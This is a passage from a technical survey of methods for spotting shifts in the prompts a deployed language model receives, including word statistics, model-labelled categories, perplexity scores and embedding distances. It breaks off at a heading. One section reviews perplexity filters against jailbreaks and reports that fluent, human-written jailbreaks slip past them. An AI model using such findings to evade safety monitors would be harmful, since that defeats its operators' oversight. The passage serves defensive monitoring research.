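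A less drastic method keeps all the words but changes their weights. Gerlach and colleagues replace Shannon entropy with a generalized entropy of order α, under which a word that disappears contributes in proportion to its frequency raised to the power α. They suggest α = 2, which makes common words dominate and lets the error shrink as fast as it would without rare words. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, tested whether such measures could tell if two whole books had the same author, subject or period. They got their best results with α between 0.6 and 0.8, which gives rare words more weight than Shannon entropy does. The disagreement probably reflects a trade-off, since rare words are the most informative about a text's subject but also the hardest to measure. I expect α = 2 to be safer for samples of short prompts.

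Differences in text length also distort vocabulary comparisons that ignore word frequencies. The Jaccard distance between two texts is one minus the share of all their distinct words that occur in both. Shade and Altmann show that it cannot fall below (h^β − 1)/(h^β + 1) when one text is h times as long as the other and vocabulary grows as length to the power β. With β = 0.5 and a fourfold difference in length, the minimum is a third, even if both texts come from the same source. If an operator's users started pasting in documents, the longer inputs would therefore register as a large change of vocabulary.

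### What word counts catch and miss

Word counts work well when the shift brings different words. A new product name, a new language, pasted code or a change of format will alter the counts. So will a template, a fixed text that a user or a program sends repeatedly with small changes. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, looked for templates in WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the prompt collection that Seegmiller and Preum used, and found that 39% of its conversations begin with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. One template, which gives the model a persona for a game's chat group, accounts for more than 200,000 conversations. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in intense spikes after September 2024. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed more templated prompts among high-volume users.

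Exact matching of this kind fails as soon as the wording varies, and so do word counts in general. "How do I descale the kettle?" and "What gets limescale out of a boiler jug?" share almost no words, so a change in phrasing looks like a change in topic. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes the same problem with using word overlap to compare model outputs, which counts any rewording as change and can still miss a subtle change of meaning. Word counts also miss words that change meaning without changing frequency. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024) reviews 48 papers on drift in streams of text and reports that such changes can happen within weeks or even hours. Only one of the datasets in those papers had labelled drifts, so there has been little opportunity to check how many drifts any method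 detects.

Language models' writing can change more than people's in wording but less in meaning. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Cao, Go and colleagues took 6,086 documents written over several years by 412 people and had three language models write a counterpart to each. They then measured how far each author's average vector moved from year to year. With TF-IDF, which measures wording, the human's average moved further than the matching model's for only 10% to 33% of authors, depending on the model and the prompting. With sentence embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning, the human's moved further for 75% to 86%. These texts are articles and posts, not prompts, but they show that an operator can't safely infer the result of one measure from the other.

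Shade and Altmann's results on books suggest that the best representation depends on what has changed. Each figure below is the probability that two books from the same group are closer than two from different groups, using the best measure for each representation. Chance is 0.5.

| What the books share | Vocabulary | Word frequencies | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 0.796 | 0.874 | 0.860 |
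| Subject | 0.633 | 0.675 | 0.697 |
| Period | 0.595 | 0.571 | 0.536 |

Embeddings did best for author and subject when the texts were cut to between 10 and 1,000 words. Many prompts are that short. The embedding model was small and could process only 256 tokens, so a current one might do even better.

### Categories assigned by a model

A language model can assign "descale the kettle" and "limescale in a boiler jug" to the same category, so paraphrase is no longer a problem. The categories are also few enough that their shares can be estimated well. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to assign one of nine intents and one of thirty subject areas to conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampling about 1,000 a day from April to September 2024. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson then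 followed individual users and found that their habits hardly changed. Most of the shift came from new users with different habits, which could not have been discovered by comparing category shares alone.

Labelling errors usually make a shift look smaller. In *ShareChat* (2025), a small model from 2024 sorted messages into 24 topics and agreed with human labels on 82 of 100. Suppose the appliance company's classifier is right 82% of the time on refund questions and on everything else. If the true share of refund questions rises from 20% to 30%, the labelled share rises from 30.8% to 37.2%, so about a third of the change disappears. Better models reduce the loss, but some categories are hard for anyone to apply.

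A label may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson had their model judge whether each conversation completed the user's task. Two people who checked the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Many conversations that the model marked as incomplete contained no task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson ended up treating the label as a rough measure of how concrete the task was.

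### ProxyDrift, a deployed system

Levit and colleagues built Microsoft's ProxyDrift for a product whose prompts they are not allowed to read. Their description of it is the most detailed public account of category-based monitoring in live use. A language model assigns values on 17 of the system's 21 dimensions, including 25 possible intents, 21 subject areas, formality, emotion and the kind of document requested. Ordinary software measures the other four: characters, words, language and attached files. If the model's output breaks the required format, the system sends the model a description of the error and retries, up to ten times. Each day, the system counts the labels and tabulates their shares for each dimension.

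For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes the Jensen-Shannon distance d between production traffic and an offline evaluation set. Levit and colleagues chose this distance because it penalizes categories that are common in one and missing from the other. They then rescale it. The system shuffles the evaluation set's shares among the categories 50,000 times, computes the average distance after shuffling, and defines the alignment score as

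a = max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled distance).

A score of 1 means identical shares, and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffling. For example, if the shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in production and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) in the evaluation set, two-thirds of the shuffles leave the distance at 0.394 and the rest raise it to 0.558, so the average is 0.449. The alignment is therefore 1 − 0.394/0.449, or 0.12. Levit and colleagues label scores below a third "bad".

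This calibration doesn't use the number of prompts, so 50 prompts and 50,000 with the same shares get the same score. It therefore isn't a significance test, and an operator who wants to know whether a difference could be due to chance needs the pooled baseline described by Gerlach and colleagues. The calibration also gives odd results when production traffic is spread evenly. If production splits 50/50 between two categories and the evaluation set splits 51/49, shuffling doesn't change the distance, and the formula gives an alignment of 0.

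To combine the dimensions, ProxyDrift takes a weighted average. Experts set the weights by hand, on the view that a change in what users want matters far more than a change in how formally they ask. The system then reduces the weight of dimensions that repeat information from others. It goes through them in order of weight times entropy, and multiplies each weight by

max(0, 1 − 0.8 × Σ MI(i, j)/H_i),

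where the sum runs over the dimensions j already processed, and MI(i, j) is the mutual information, the amount that dimension j reveals about dimension i. If the word count determines 90% of the entropy of the character count, the character count keeps 28% of its weight. Without this discount, growth in prompt length would count twice. The sum can overcorrect, though: if three earlier dimensions each reveal the same 42% of a fourth, the fourth drops out entirely even though 58% of its information is new.

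Naveed and colleagues conclude from their review that monitoring is better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they do any harm. ProxyDrift tries to address this limitation by linking categories to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across 5,293 interactions, seven dimensions consistently helped to predict the rating. They included intent, emotion, subject area and formality, which was the experts' example of something that matters less. Users whose requests showed frustration gave a thumbs-down 93% of the time. It is hard to say how unusual that is, because Levit and colleagues compare such figures with a baseline of 27% thumbs-up but elsewhere describe the same dataset as 70.5% positive.

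The main evaluation compared a week of production traffic from April 2026 with three test sets for creating Excel files. A set that staff assembled by hand over the years scored 0.284. Two synthetic sets, which the system generated from the production statistics, scored 0.897 and 0.917. The low score is good evidence that the old tests did not resemble real use. The high scores show that the system can reproduce the statistics it started from, which is useful for building test sets but is not evidence that it detects shift. Levit and colleagues did not introduce a known shift to see whether the score would fall, and they report no false alarm rate.

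The synthetic set that scored 0.897 draws each dimension independently, which removes every link between dimensions and produces combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone. The other synthetic set preserves many of those links and scores only 0.02 higher. The overall score is an average over single dimensions, so it would barely change under a shift like the appliance company's move towards casual orders and formal repairs.

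### Changes that have no category

A fixed list of categories cannot show changes within a category. For example, ProxyDrift's highest category for word count is "100 or more", and the growth in prompt length that Aubakirova and colleagues saw on OpenRouter would fall almost entirely within it. Rare values can also disappear. When Levit and colleagues generated synthetic prompts from labels and then classified those prompts, the ones generated from "curiosity" and "uncertainty" were often labelled "neutral".

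The problem with topics is that the people who write the list have to anticipate the uses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). They labelled the conversations with OpenAI's own list of 24 topics and also used an algorithm to group them by similarity. The groups included health questions in India and Brazil and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. On OpenAI's list, a question about symptoms and one about religious practice can both count as "Practical Guidance", so that category's share would stay the same if one replaced the other.

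An "other" category helps only if the classifier assigns new uses to it and little else. In *ShareChat*, 19% of requests fell into "Other/Unknown", where a new use making up 1% of traffic would be easy to overlook.

The alternative is to derive the categories from the prompts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system that does this in *Clio* (2024):

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating the task, and leaves out private details.
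2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into k clusters, each made up of the vectors closest to its centre.
4. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The system groups the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can move from "writing" down to something much more specific.

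Clio can reveal uses that nobody named in advance. Anthropic ran it after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections, to look for problems it had not foreseen. In another case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of the abuses they found would have evaded string matching because their formats varied.

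Clio's designers tested it on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. This result supports using Clio to describe traffic, but it is weaker evidence that Clio can detect change, because the test did not add a small new topic and check whether a cluster formed around it. The designers say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and cannot prove that something is absent. Its ordinary reports also leave out small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which challenges those protections, gives the example of leaving out clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Under that limit, a new use with 40 conversations out of 100,000 would never reach an analyst. Anthropic does not apply the minimum size when it runs Clio for safety investigations.

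Derived categories also make it harder to compare one month with another. If an operator clusters January's and June's prompts separately, the two sets of clusters can differ even if the traffic has not changed, because k-means can divide similar data in different ways. The operator can avoid this by clustering both months together, without using the month as an input, and then comparing each cluster's share. The operator can also derive a list of categories once and keep it. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a live platform where researchers clustered users' messages, had a language model merge the clusters into 44 intents, and revised the result by hand. Such a list fits the platform better than a generic one, but it is still fixed, so the operator has to repeat the clustering from time to time and relabel the reference sample whenever the list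 changes.

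## How improbable a language model finds the prompt

A fixed list of categories can miss a use that nobody anticipated. A language model can give a probability to any text, so an operator can score a new kind of prompt without first defining a category for it. The usual score is perplexity, which is high when the model gives the text's tokens low probabilities.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

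A language model reads a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ).

The term −log p is the surprisal of one token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 1/20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats. If every token in a prompt has that probability, the perplexity is 20, the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely at each position.

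The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprisal. It ranks prompts in the same order as perplexity and is safer to average across a sample. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia. Repeating the last token of each passage once raised perplexity for 70% of the passages but lowered the average from 412 to 235, because a few enormous values dominated the average. An operator comparing two samples of prompts should therefore use average surprisal, or compare the whole distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

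Perplexities from different models aren't directly comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a prompt a total surprisal of 60 nats. If one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, the perplexities are about 20 and 7. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem.

### Three models, three kinds of surprise

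The formula contains no reference sample. If the operator uses a general model, perplexity depends on that model's training data, most of which has nothing to do with the operator's users. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this connection using OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that perplexity was highly correlated with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data. For the appliance company, a general model would give high perplexity to a string of encoded characters but not to a request for a sonnet about a cat, because poems and text about cats are common on the web.

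The deployed model can also score prompts. It already computes the probabilities when it processes a prompt, so the score need not add much computation, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. Its probabilities can also reflect what comes before the prompt. For example, "Yes" is much easier to predict after "Shall I refund the kettle?" than on its own, and a sonnet may be slightly more surprising after a system prompt about kitchen appliances. However, the operator has to rescore the reference sample after every model update.

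To make the sonnet clearly surprising, the company can fine-tune a model on its launch-month prompts. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this with computer logs, training a language model on normal entries and flagging any entry whose perplexity, given the entries before it, exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that attacks differ from normal activity in vocabulary, syntax or the order of events. With prompts, the company should keep some reference prompts out of the fine-tuning and compute the baseline scores from those, because perplexity is usually lower on text the model was trained on than on new text from the same source, and that difference would look like a shift.

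The choice of model also matters if more users start sending prompts written by AI. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of AI-written social media posts, found that log-likelihood typically separated AI text from human text best when computed by the model that wrote the AI text. Two monitors using different models could therefore measure different amounts of change in the same traffic.

### Length, repetition and broad training

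Short prompts tend to have high perplexity because the model has little context for predicting them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has a perplexity of 188 on its own. The sentence before it, also about Nero, has a perplexity of 77, and the two together have a perplexity of 61. These figures imply that the quoted sentence's perplexity falls to about 40 when the model has read the one before it. Across the Wikipedia passages, perplexity was fairly stable above about 100 tokens. Many chat prompts are much shorter, so a move from short questions to pasted documents could lower average perplexity even if the documents were new to the company.

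Using the total surprisal instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because every extra token adds to the total. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treated long posts from online newsgroups as normal and short excerpts from film reviews as novel. The total likelihood from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave an AUROC of 0.008, because almost every excerpt was so short that its likelihood was higher than that of the posts.

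Repetition lowers perplexity, as it did for some of the texts in Arora and colleagues' experiments. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times, average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that highly repetitive, incoherent answers could also get low perplexity from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. A monitor that flags only high values would therefore miss the output of a faulty script that pastes the same line 50 times. Flagging unusually low values as well would catch it.

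Trivial edits can also change perplexity a lot. When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. People often leave out the full stop in a chat window, so the same questions from two groups of users could get quite different scores.

Broad training causes a different problem by making too few inputs improbable. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that detailed answers written under odd constraints, such as avoiding commas or the word "the", had only 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers under a Llama base model and 1.51 times under a Mistral one. If prose without "the" is nearly as predictable as normal prose to a model trained on much of the web, perplexity is unlikely to change much when only the topic changes.

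Some ordinary text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't guess the digits of a random order number, so each digit adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the prompt's negative log-likelihood. A pasted list of order numbers will have a high perplexity even if many customers send such lists.

### Likelihood ratios

The standard correction is to compare two models. Let p_R be a model fitted to the reference prompts and p_0 a more general one. The novelty score is

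r(x) = log p_0(x) − log p_R(x),

which is high when the general model predicts the prompt better than the reference model does. Suppose the company receives a question about an order, with an eight-digit order number, and a request for a poem. The surprisals in nats might be:

| Text | Reference model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Order question, words | 4 | 12 |
| Order question, number | 18.4 | 18.4 |
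| Order question, total | 22.4 | 30.4 |
| Poem request, total | 20 | 14 |

The order question is less probable than the poem under the reference model alone. The ratio reverses this ranking, with −8 for the order question and +6 for the poem. The order number is equally improbable under both models, so it cancels out of the ratio.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a version of this correction in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume that an input consists of a background part B and a semantic part S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). If both models predict the background equally well, its terms cancel, leaving

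r(x) ≈ log p_0(x_S) − log p_R(x_S).

The background model is a second network trained on reference inputs in which some of the characters, usually 10% to 20%, have been randomly replaced. This damages the meaningful patterns but preserves overall statistics. In a test on DNA from bacteria discovered after a cut-off date, plain likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, and detected the new bacteria with an AUROC of 0.626. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods raised this to 0.755. When the normal images were clothes and the novel ones were handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. Plain likelihood had ranked the digits as more normal than the clothes because the digits had more black background, which is easy to predict.

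This correction may hide background shifts from anyone monitoring prompts, and those are the shifts that perplexity was mainly good at detecting in the experiments by Arora and colleagues. The background model also has to be trained and tuned. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticizes the method for adding two settings to choose. It proposes correcting for the complexity of the input instead, measured roughly by how far ordinary compression software can shrink the data. For prompts, such a correction should help with repetition, because repeated text compresses well.

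The operator of a language model may already have both models needed for the ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a pretrained model as p_0 and its fine-tuned version as p_R. In their account, any score for single prompts needs a guess about how novel inputs are distributed, and the pretrained model serves as that guess. Using plain likelihood amounts to guessing that all strings are equally likely, but a novel prompt is much more likely to be ordinary language on another subject, which a pretrained model represents well. The ratio would be the best possible score if the pretrained model matched the distribution of novel inputs exactly.

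On the newsgroup posts and film reviews, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000. The gains were smaller when the novel texts resembled the normal ones. For requests outside a virtual assistant's 150 known intents, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.821 for plain likelihood. A method that also used the intent labels reached 0.982, so an operator with good labels should probably use them.

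*Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting a background model's log-likelihood, which gives a likelihood ratio, widens the average gap between normal and novel inputs only if the background model gives novel inputs a higher average log-likelihood than normal ones. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which a general model predicts poorly, and on a collection of such messages the ratio scored 0.866, against 0.960 for plain likelihood. The ratio did better on the Enron emails, where spam looks more like ordinary writing, scoring 0.991 against 0.721.

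The ratio works less well on short questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied it to a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, with maths problems as the normal inputs. It detected questions about everyday physical tasks with an AUROC of 0.968, but scored only 0.130 on yes-or-no questions and 0.214 on questions about encyclopedia passages, both far below chance. They attribute the low scores to the shortness of the questions. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning often trains a model on the answers, which may not make it better at predicting the questions. A company that wants a ratio for prompts should fine-tune the model on the prompts themselves.

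A ratio computed from totals still grows with length. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), which uses such ratios on models' answers, checks for this by fitting a regression on length and keeping only the variation that length doesn't explain. Most results for single answers changed by at most 0.01, but one fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The same check takes little compute on prompts.

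### Windowed perplexity

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each and 20 strange ones at 9 nats each. The average is (180 × 3 + 20 × 9)/200 = 3.6 nats, so the strange passage raises perplexity only from about 20 to 37. Many harmless prompts differ from each other by more than that. But a window that covers just the 20 strange tokens averages 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100.

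Windowed perplexity divides the prompt into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each and uses the highest. The result depends on where the windows fall. If the prompt is cut into fixed blocks of 20 tokens and the strange passage falls half in one block and half in the next, each block averages 6 nats and has a perplexity of only about 400. Blocks of 10 tokens solve the problem here, because a passage of 20 tokens always fills at least one of them. Overlapping windows also solve it, but they require more comparisons.

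Taking the highest value makes long prompts more likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose one normal block in a thousand exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 200 tokens contains 20 blocks of 10 and has a 2% chance of a false alarm. A prompt of 6,000 tokens, roughly the average that OpenRouter's traffic reached, contains 600 blocks and has a 45% chance. The threshold therefore has to rise with the length of the prompt, or an increase in length will look like an increase in strange passages.

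### Perplexity filters for jailbreaks

Researchers turned to perplexity as a defence in 2023, after an automated attack had produced jailbreaks by adding a random-looking string to a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters, one that checked the perplexity of the whole prompt and one that checked it in blocks of 10 tokens. The added strings were 20 tokens long. Five chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, computed the perplexity of the prompts sent to them. The researchers set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of these would set off the filter.

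The whole-prompt filter caught all the attacks on four models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught all of them on every model. The whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of normal instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chat models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from about 3% to 16%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for rejecting prompts outright, but thought a flag could usefully trigger further checks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack of this kind, a rate of 6.3% means about 63 false flags for every attack caught.

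In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) examined false positives by using GPT-2 to score 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts and about 175,000 normal prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some normal prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these normal prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. One-word messages such as "continue" had no defined score because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

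The attacks were rarely short because they added a long string to a complete request, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. They judged it by F2, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and gives recall more weight. The classifier scored 94.2% on the test set, compared with 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks, and its scores imply almost no false alarms. This is a good result, but it covers only one attack and one mix of normal prompts. A company whose customers paste in long lists of serial numbers might see many more false alarms, because those prompts are long and unpredictable.

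The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which were fluent and had perplexity similar to that of normal prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* found the same pattern with Gemini 1.5 models, where a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on unreadable attack text but poorly on readable text. In Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy's *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records based on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts at any of five thresholds.

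If fluent jailbreaks and normal prompts have the same range of perplexities, any threshold low enough to catch the jailbreaks also flags many of the normal prompts.

### Unusual wording and unusual purposes

Perplexity depends on how a prompt is worded, so it can change even when the meaning stays the same. Haller and colleagues altered factual statements with typos, inverted word order and translation into French and Spanish. These changes kept the meaning but made the statements less like a model's training data, and the researchers used perplexity to measure how much less. They tested models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and found that as perplexity rose, it became harder to tell true statements from false ones using the models' internal vectors. A rise in perplexity may therefore be worth investigating even when users are asking for the same things as before.

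A new use phrased in ordinary English is more worrying for an operator who relies on perplexity alone. A general model will assign low perplexity to "Which painkillers can I take with blood pressure tablets?", even though the question is a completely new use for an assistant that answers questions about kettles. A likelihood ratio with a model fine-tuned on the company's prompts would probably flag it, because customers rarely mention tablets. The ratio would be much less useful for detecting someone who wrote "Please confirm that you have refunded order 1182" to obtain a false receipt, since honest customers send the same sentence.

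## Distances between embeddings from a separate model

An embedding model, or encoder, places texts about similar things close together, so a new use should stand out even when its wording is familiar. For example, a question about painkillers and blood pressure tablets is written in ordinary English, but its embedding should be far from those of questions about kettles.

### From a prompt to a vector

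Most encoders follow the same steps:

1. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens and discards any beyond its maximum length.
2. It computes a vector for each token, which depends on the tokens around it.
3. It combines these into one vector, often by averaging them or by keeping only the last one.
4. It usually rescales the result to length 1.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so distance and cosine rank pairs identically.

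Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. For a text a with partner b, a common loss is

L = −log( exp(s(a, b)/t) / Σ exp(s(a, b_j)/t) ),

where s is the cosine similarity, t is a constant, and the sum runs over b and the other texts in the training batch. The loss is low when a is much closer to its partner than to the rest. If only one text in the batch is about kettles, the topic is enough to find the partner, and the encoder gains little by recording whether the text says "should" or "should not". This kind of training, called contrastive, therefore tends to preserve topic and gist and to blur finer details.

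### What embeddings keep and blur

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested ten methods for detecting novel texts on each of 33 embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 when the normal texts were encyclopedia entries of one class and the novel ones came from other classes. It was only 0.55 when the normal texts were positive film reviews and the novel ones were negative. A new topic isn't always easy to detect, though. When the normal texts were newsgroup posts on 19 subjects and the novel ones were about items for sale, the average was 0.52, probably because the normal posts already covered so many subjects.

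Embeddings are known to handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example in which a sentence should be much closer to a second sentence than to its own negation, and most general-purpose embeddings fail it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way encoders learn words from their contexts, and reports that further training on examples written by a language model helps considerably. An operator who cares about the difference between "cancel my order" and "don't cancel my order" should test whether their encoder separates the two.

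Two studies measured how negation moves a vector, though in text encoders built to match captions with sounds or images. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), changing "with" to "with no" moved the vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds mentioned. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved different concepts in roughly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the movements. If prompt encoders behave similarly, a rise in negated requests could shift the average vector of a large sample even though each prompt's vector moves only a little.

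Encoders also give too much weight to the start of a long text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the vector for a whole text with the vectors for its parts. For text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the cosine was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found the same bias in eight encoders, whose vectors changed most when text was removed from the beginning. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports one explanation, that contrastive training rewards attention to the start because writers tend to put the main point first. When a customer pastes a warranty and types a question underneath, the main point comes last. The operator can embed the question separately, or embed the prompt in pieces.

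Encoders probably blur exact format as well, since a list and a paragraph with the same content usually work equally well as the match for a given text in training. But wording still affects the embeddings. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model paraphrase, shorten, lengthen, restyle and translate texts, and asked people how well the rewrites kept the meaning. Vectors moved substantially even for rewrites that people rated as faithful, and for most kinds of rewriting the ratings explained little of the movement. Customers who start writing more formally could therefore cause a measurable shift without asking about anything new.

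### Six ways to compare vectors

The simplest way to compare the reference vectors with the current ones is to measure the distance between their means. Hotelling's T², a standard significance test for a difference in means, measures this distance relative to the data's spread. Neither method can detect a change that leaves the mean unchanged.

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares similarities within each sample with similarities between the samples. Its square has the estimate

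MMD² = (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j),

where k is a kernel, often the Gaussian k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes, for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, the MMD of two full distributions is zero only if they are identical. With finite samples, the width σ matters. A very small σ makes nearly all pairs look unrelated, while a very large one leaves MMD measuring little except the distance between means. A common default is the median distance between pairs.

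**Nearest-neighbour distance** scores a prompt's novelty by the distance from its vector to the closest, or k-th closest, reference vector. It works when normal prompts form several separate clusters. Like other novelty scores, it misses changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of prompts. To compare whole samples, an operator can pool m reference vectors with n new ones and measure the share of reference vectors whose nearest neighbour is another reference vector. Without a shift, the expected share is (m − 1)/(m + n − 1), or about half when the samples are the same size.

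**Mahalanobis distance** for a vector y is

d(y) = √( (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ),

where μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is here their covariance matrix, which records the spread in every direction. The formula treats the reference prompts as a single cloud, which suits a narrow product better than a general assistant. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 reference prompts and 1,024 dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so the operator has to collect more prompts, reduce the dimensions or adjust the estimate.

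A **domain classifier** learns to distinguish reference prompts from current ones. The operator trains it on part of each sample and measures its error rate ε on the rest. The proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), converts this error rate into a distance that is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. With samples of equal size, the best possible classifier has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so its proxy A-distance is twice the total variation distance. A real classifier misses differences that it can't express or has too little data to learn. An advantage of this method is that the operator can read the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as current.

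**MAUVE**, which Seegmiller and Preum used on WildChat, turns the vectors back into categories:

1. Pool the two samples and divide the vectors into clusters with k-means.
2. Compute each sample's share in each cluster, which gives histograms P and Q.
3. For each λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q.
4. Plot the point with coordinates exp(−c KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c KL(P‖R)), where KL(P‖R) = Σ P_i ln(P_i/R_i) and c is usually 5.
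5. Take the area under the resulting curve.

Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with no cluster in common score about 0.004. MAUVE does not detect changes within a cluster, and its value depends on the number of clusters and the sample size.

### A shift that leaves the means unchanged

In the earlier example of the appliance company, casual orders and formal repairs each grew from 25% to 40% of prompts, while the other two combinations of topic and style each fell to 10%. Suppose an encoder gives each prompt two coordinates. The first is +1 for orders and −1 for repairs, and the second is +1 for casual and −1 for formal. Both samples then have a mean of (0, 0).

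Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, fails here too. When the samples are equal in size and their means coincide, its best fit gives both coordinates a weight of zero. A classifier that can multiply the coordinates does better, because the product is positive for casual orders and formal repairs. If it labels those prompts "current", it is right about 80% of the current prompts and 50% of the reference ones, an accuracy of 65%. The full distributions give these values:

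| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 50% accuracy, proxy A-distance 0 |
| Classifier that can multiply coordinates | 65% accuracy, proxy A-distance 0.6 |
| MMD² with σ = 1 | 0.067 |
| MAUVE with a cluster for each combination | 0.88 |
| MAUVE with a cluster for each topic | 1 |

The proxy A-distance cannot exceed twice the total variation, which is 0.3 here, so no classifier could do better than 0.6. Finding the right product of coordinates is harder in practice, because an embedding with 1,024 coordinates has more than 500,000 pairs, and a classifier that can use them all needs many more prompts to avoid fitting noise.

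No single prompt is novel in this example, since every current vector coincides with a reference vector. Now suppose a new kind of prompt has its embedding at (0, 0). Its Mahalanobis distance is 0, while every normal prompt has a distance of about 1.4, so the new prompt appears the most normal. Nearest-neighbour distance correctly shows that it is novel, because the closest reference vector is about 1.4 away.

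### How the comparisons perform

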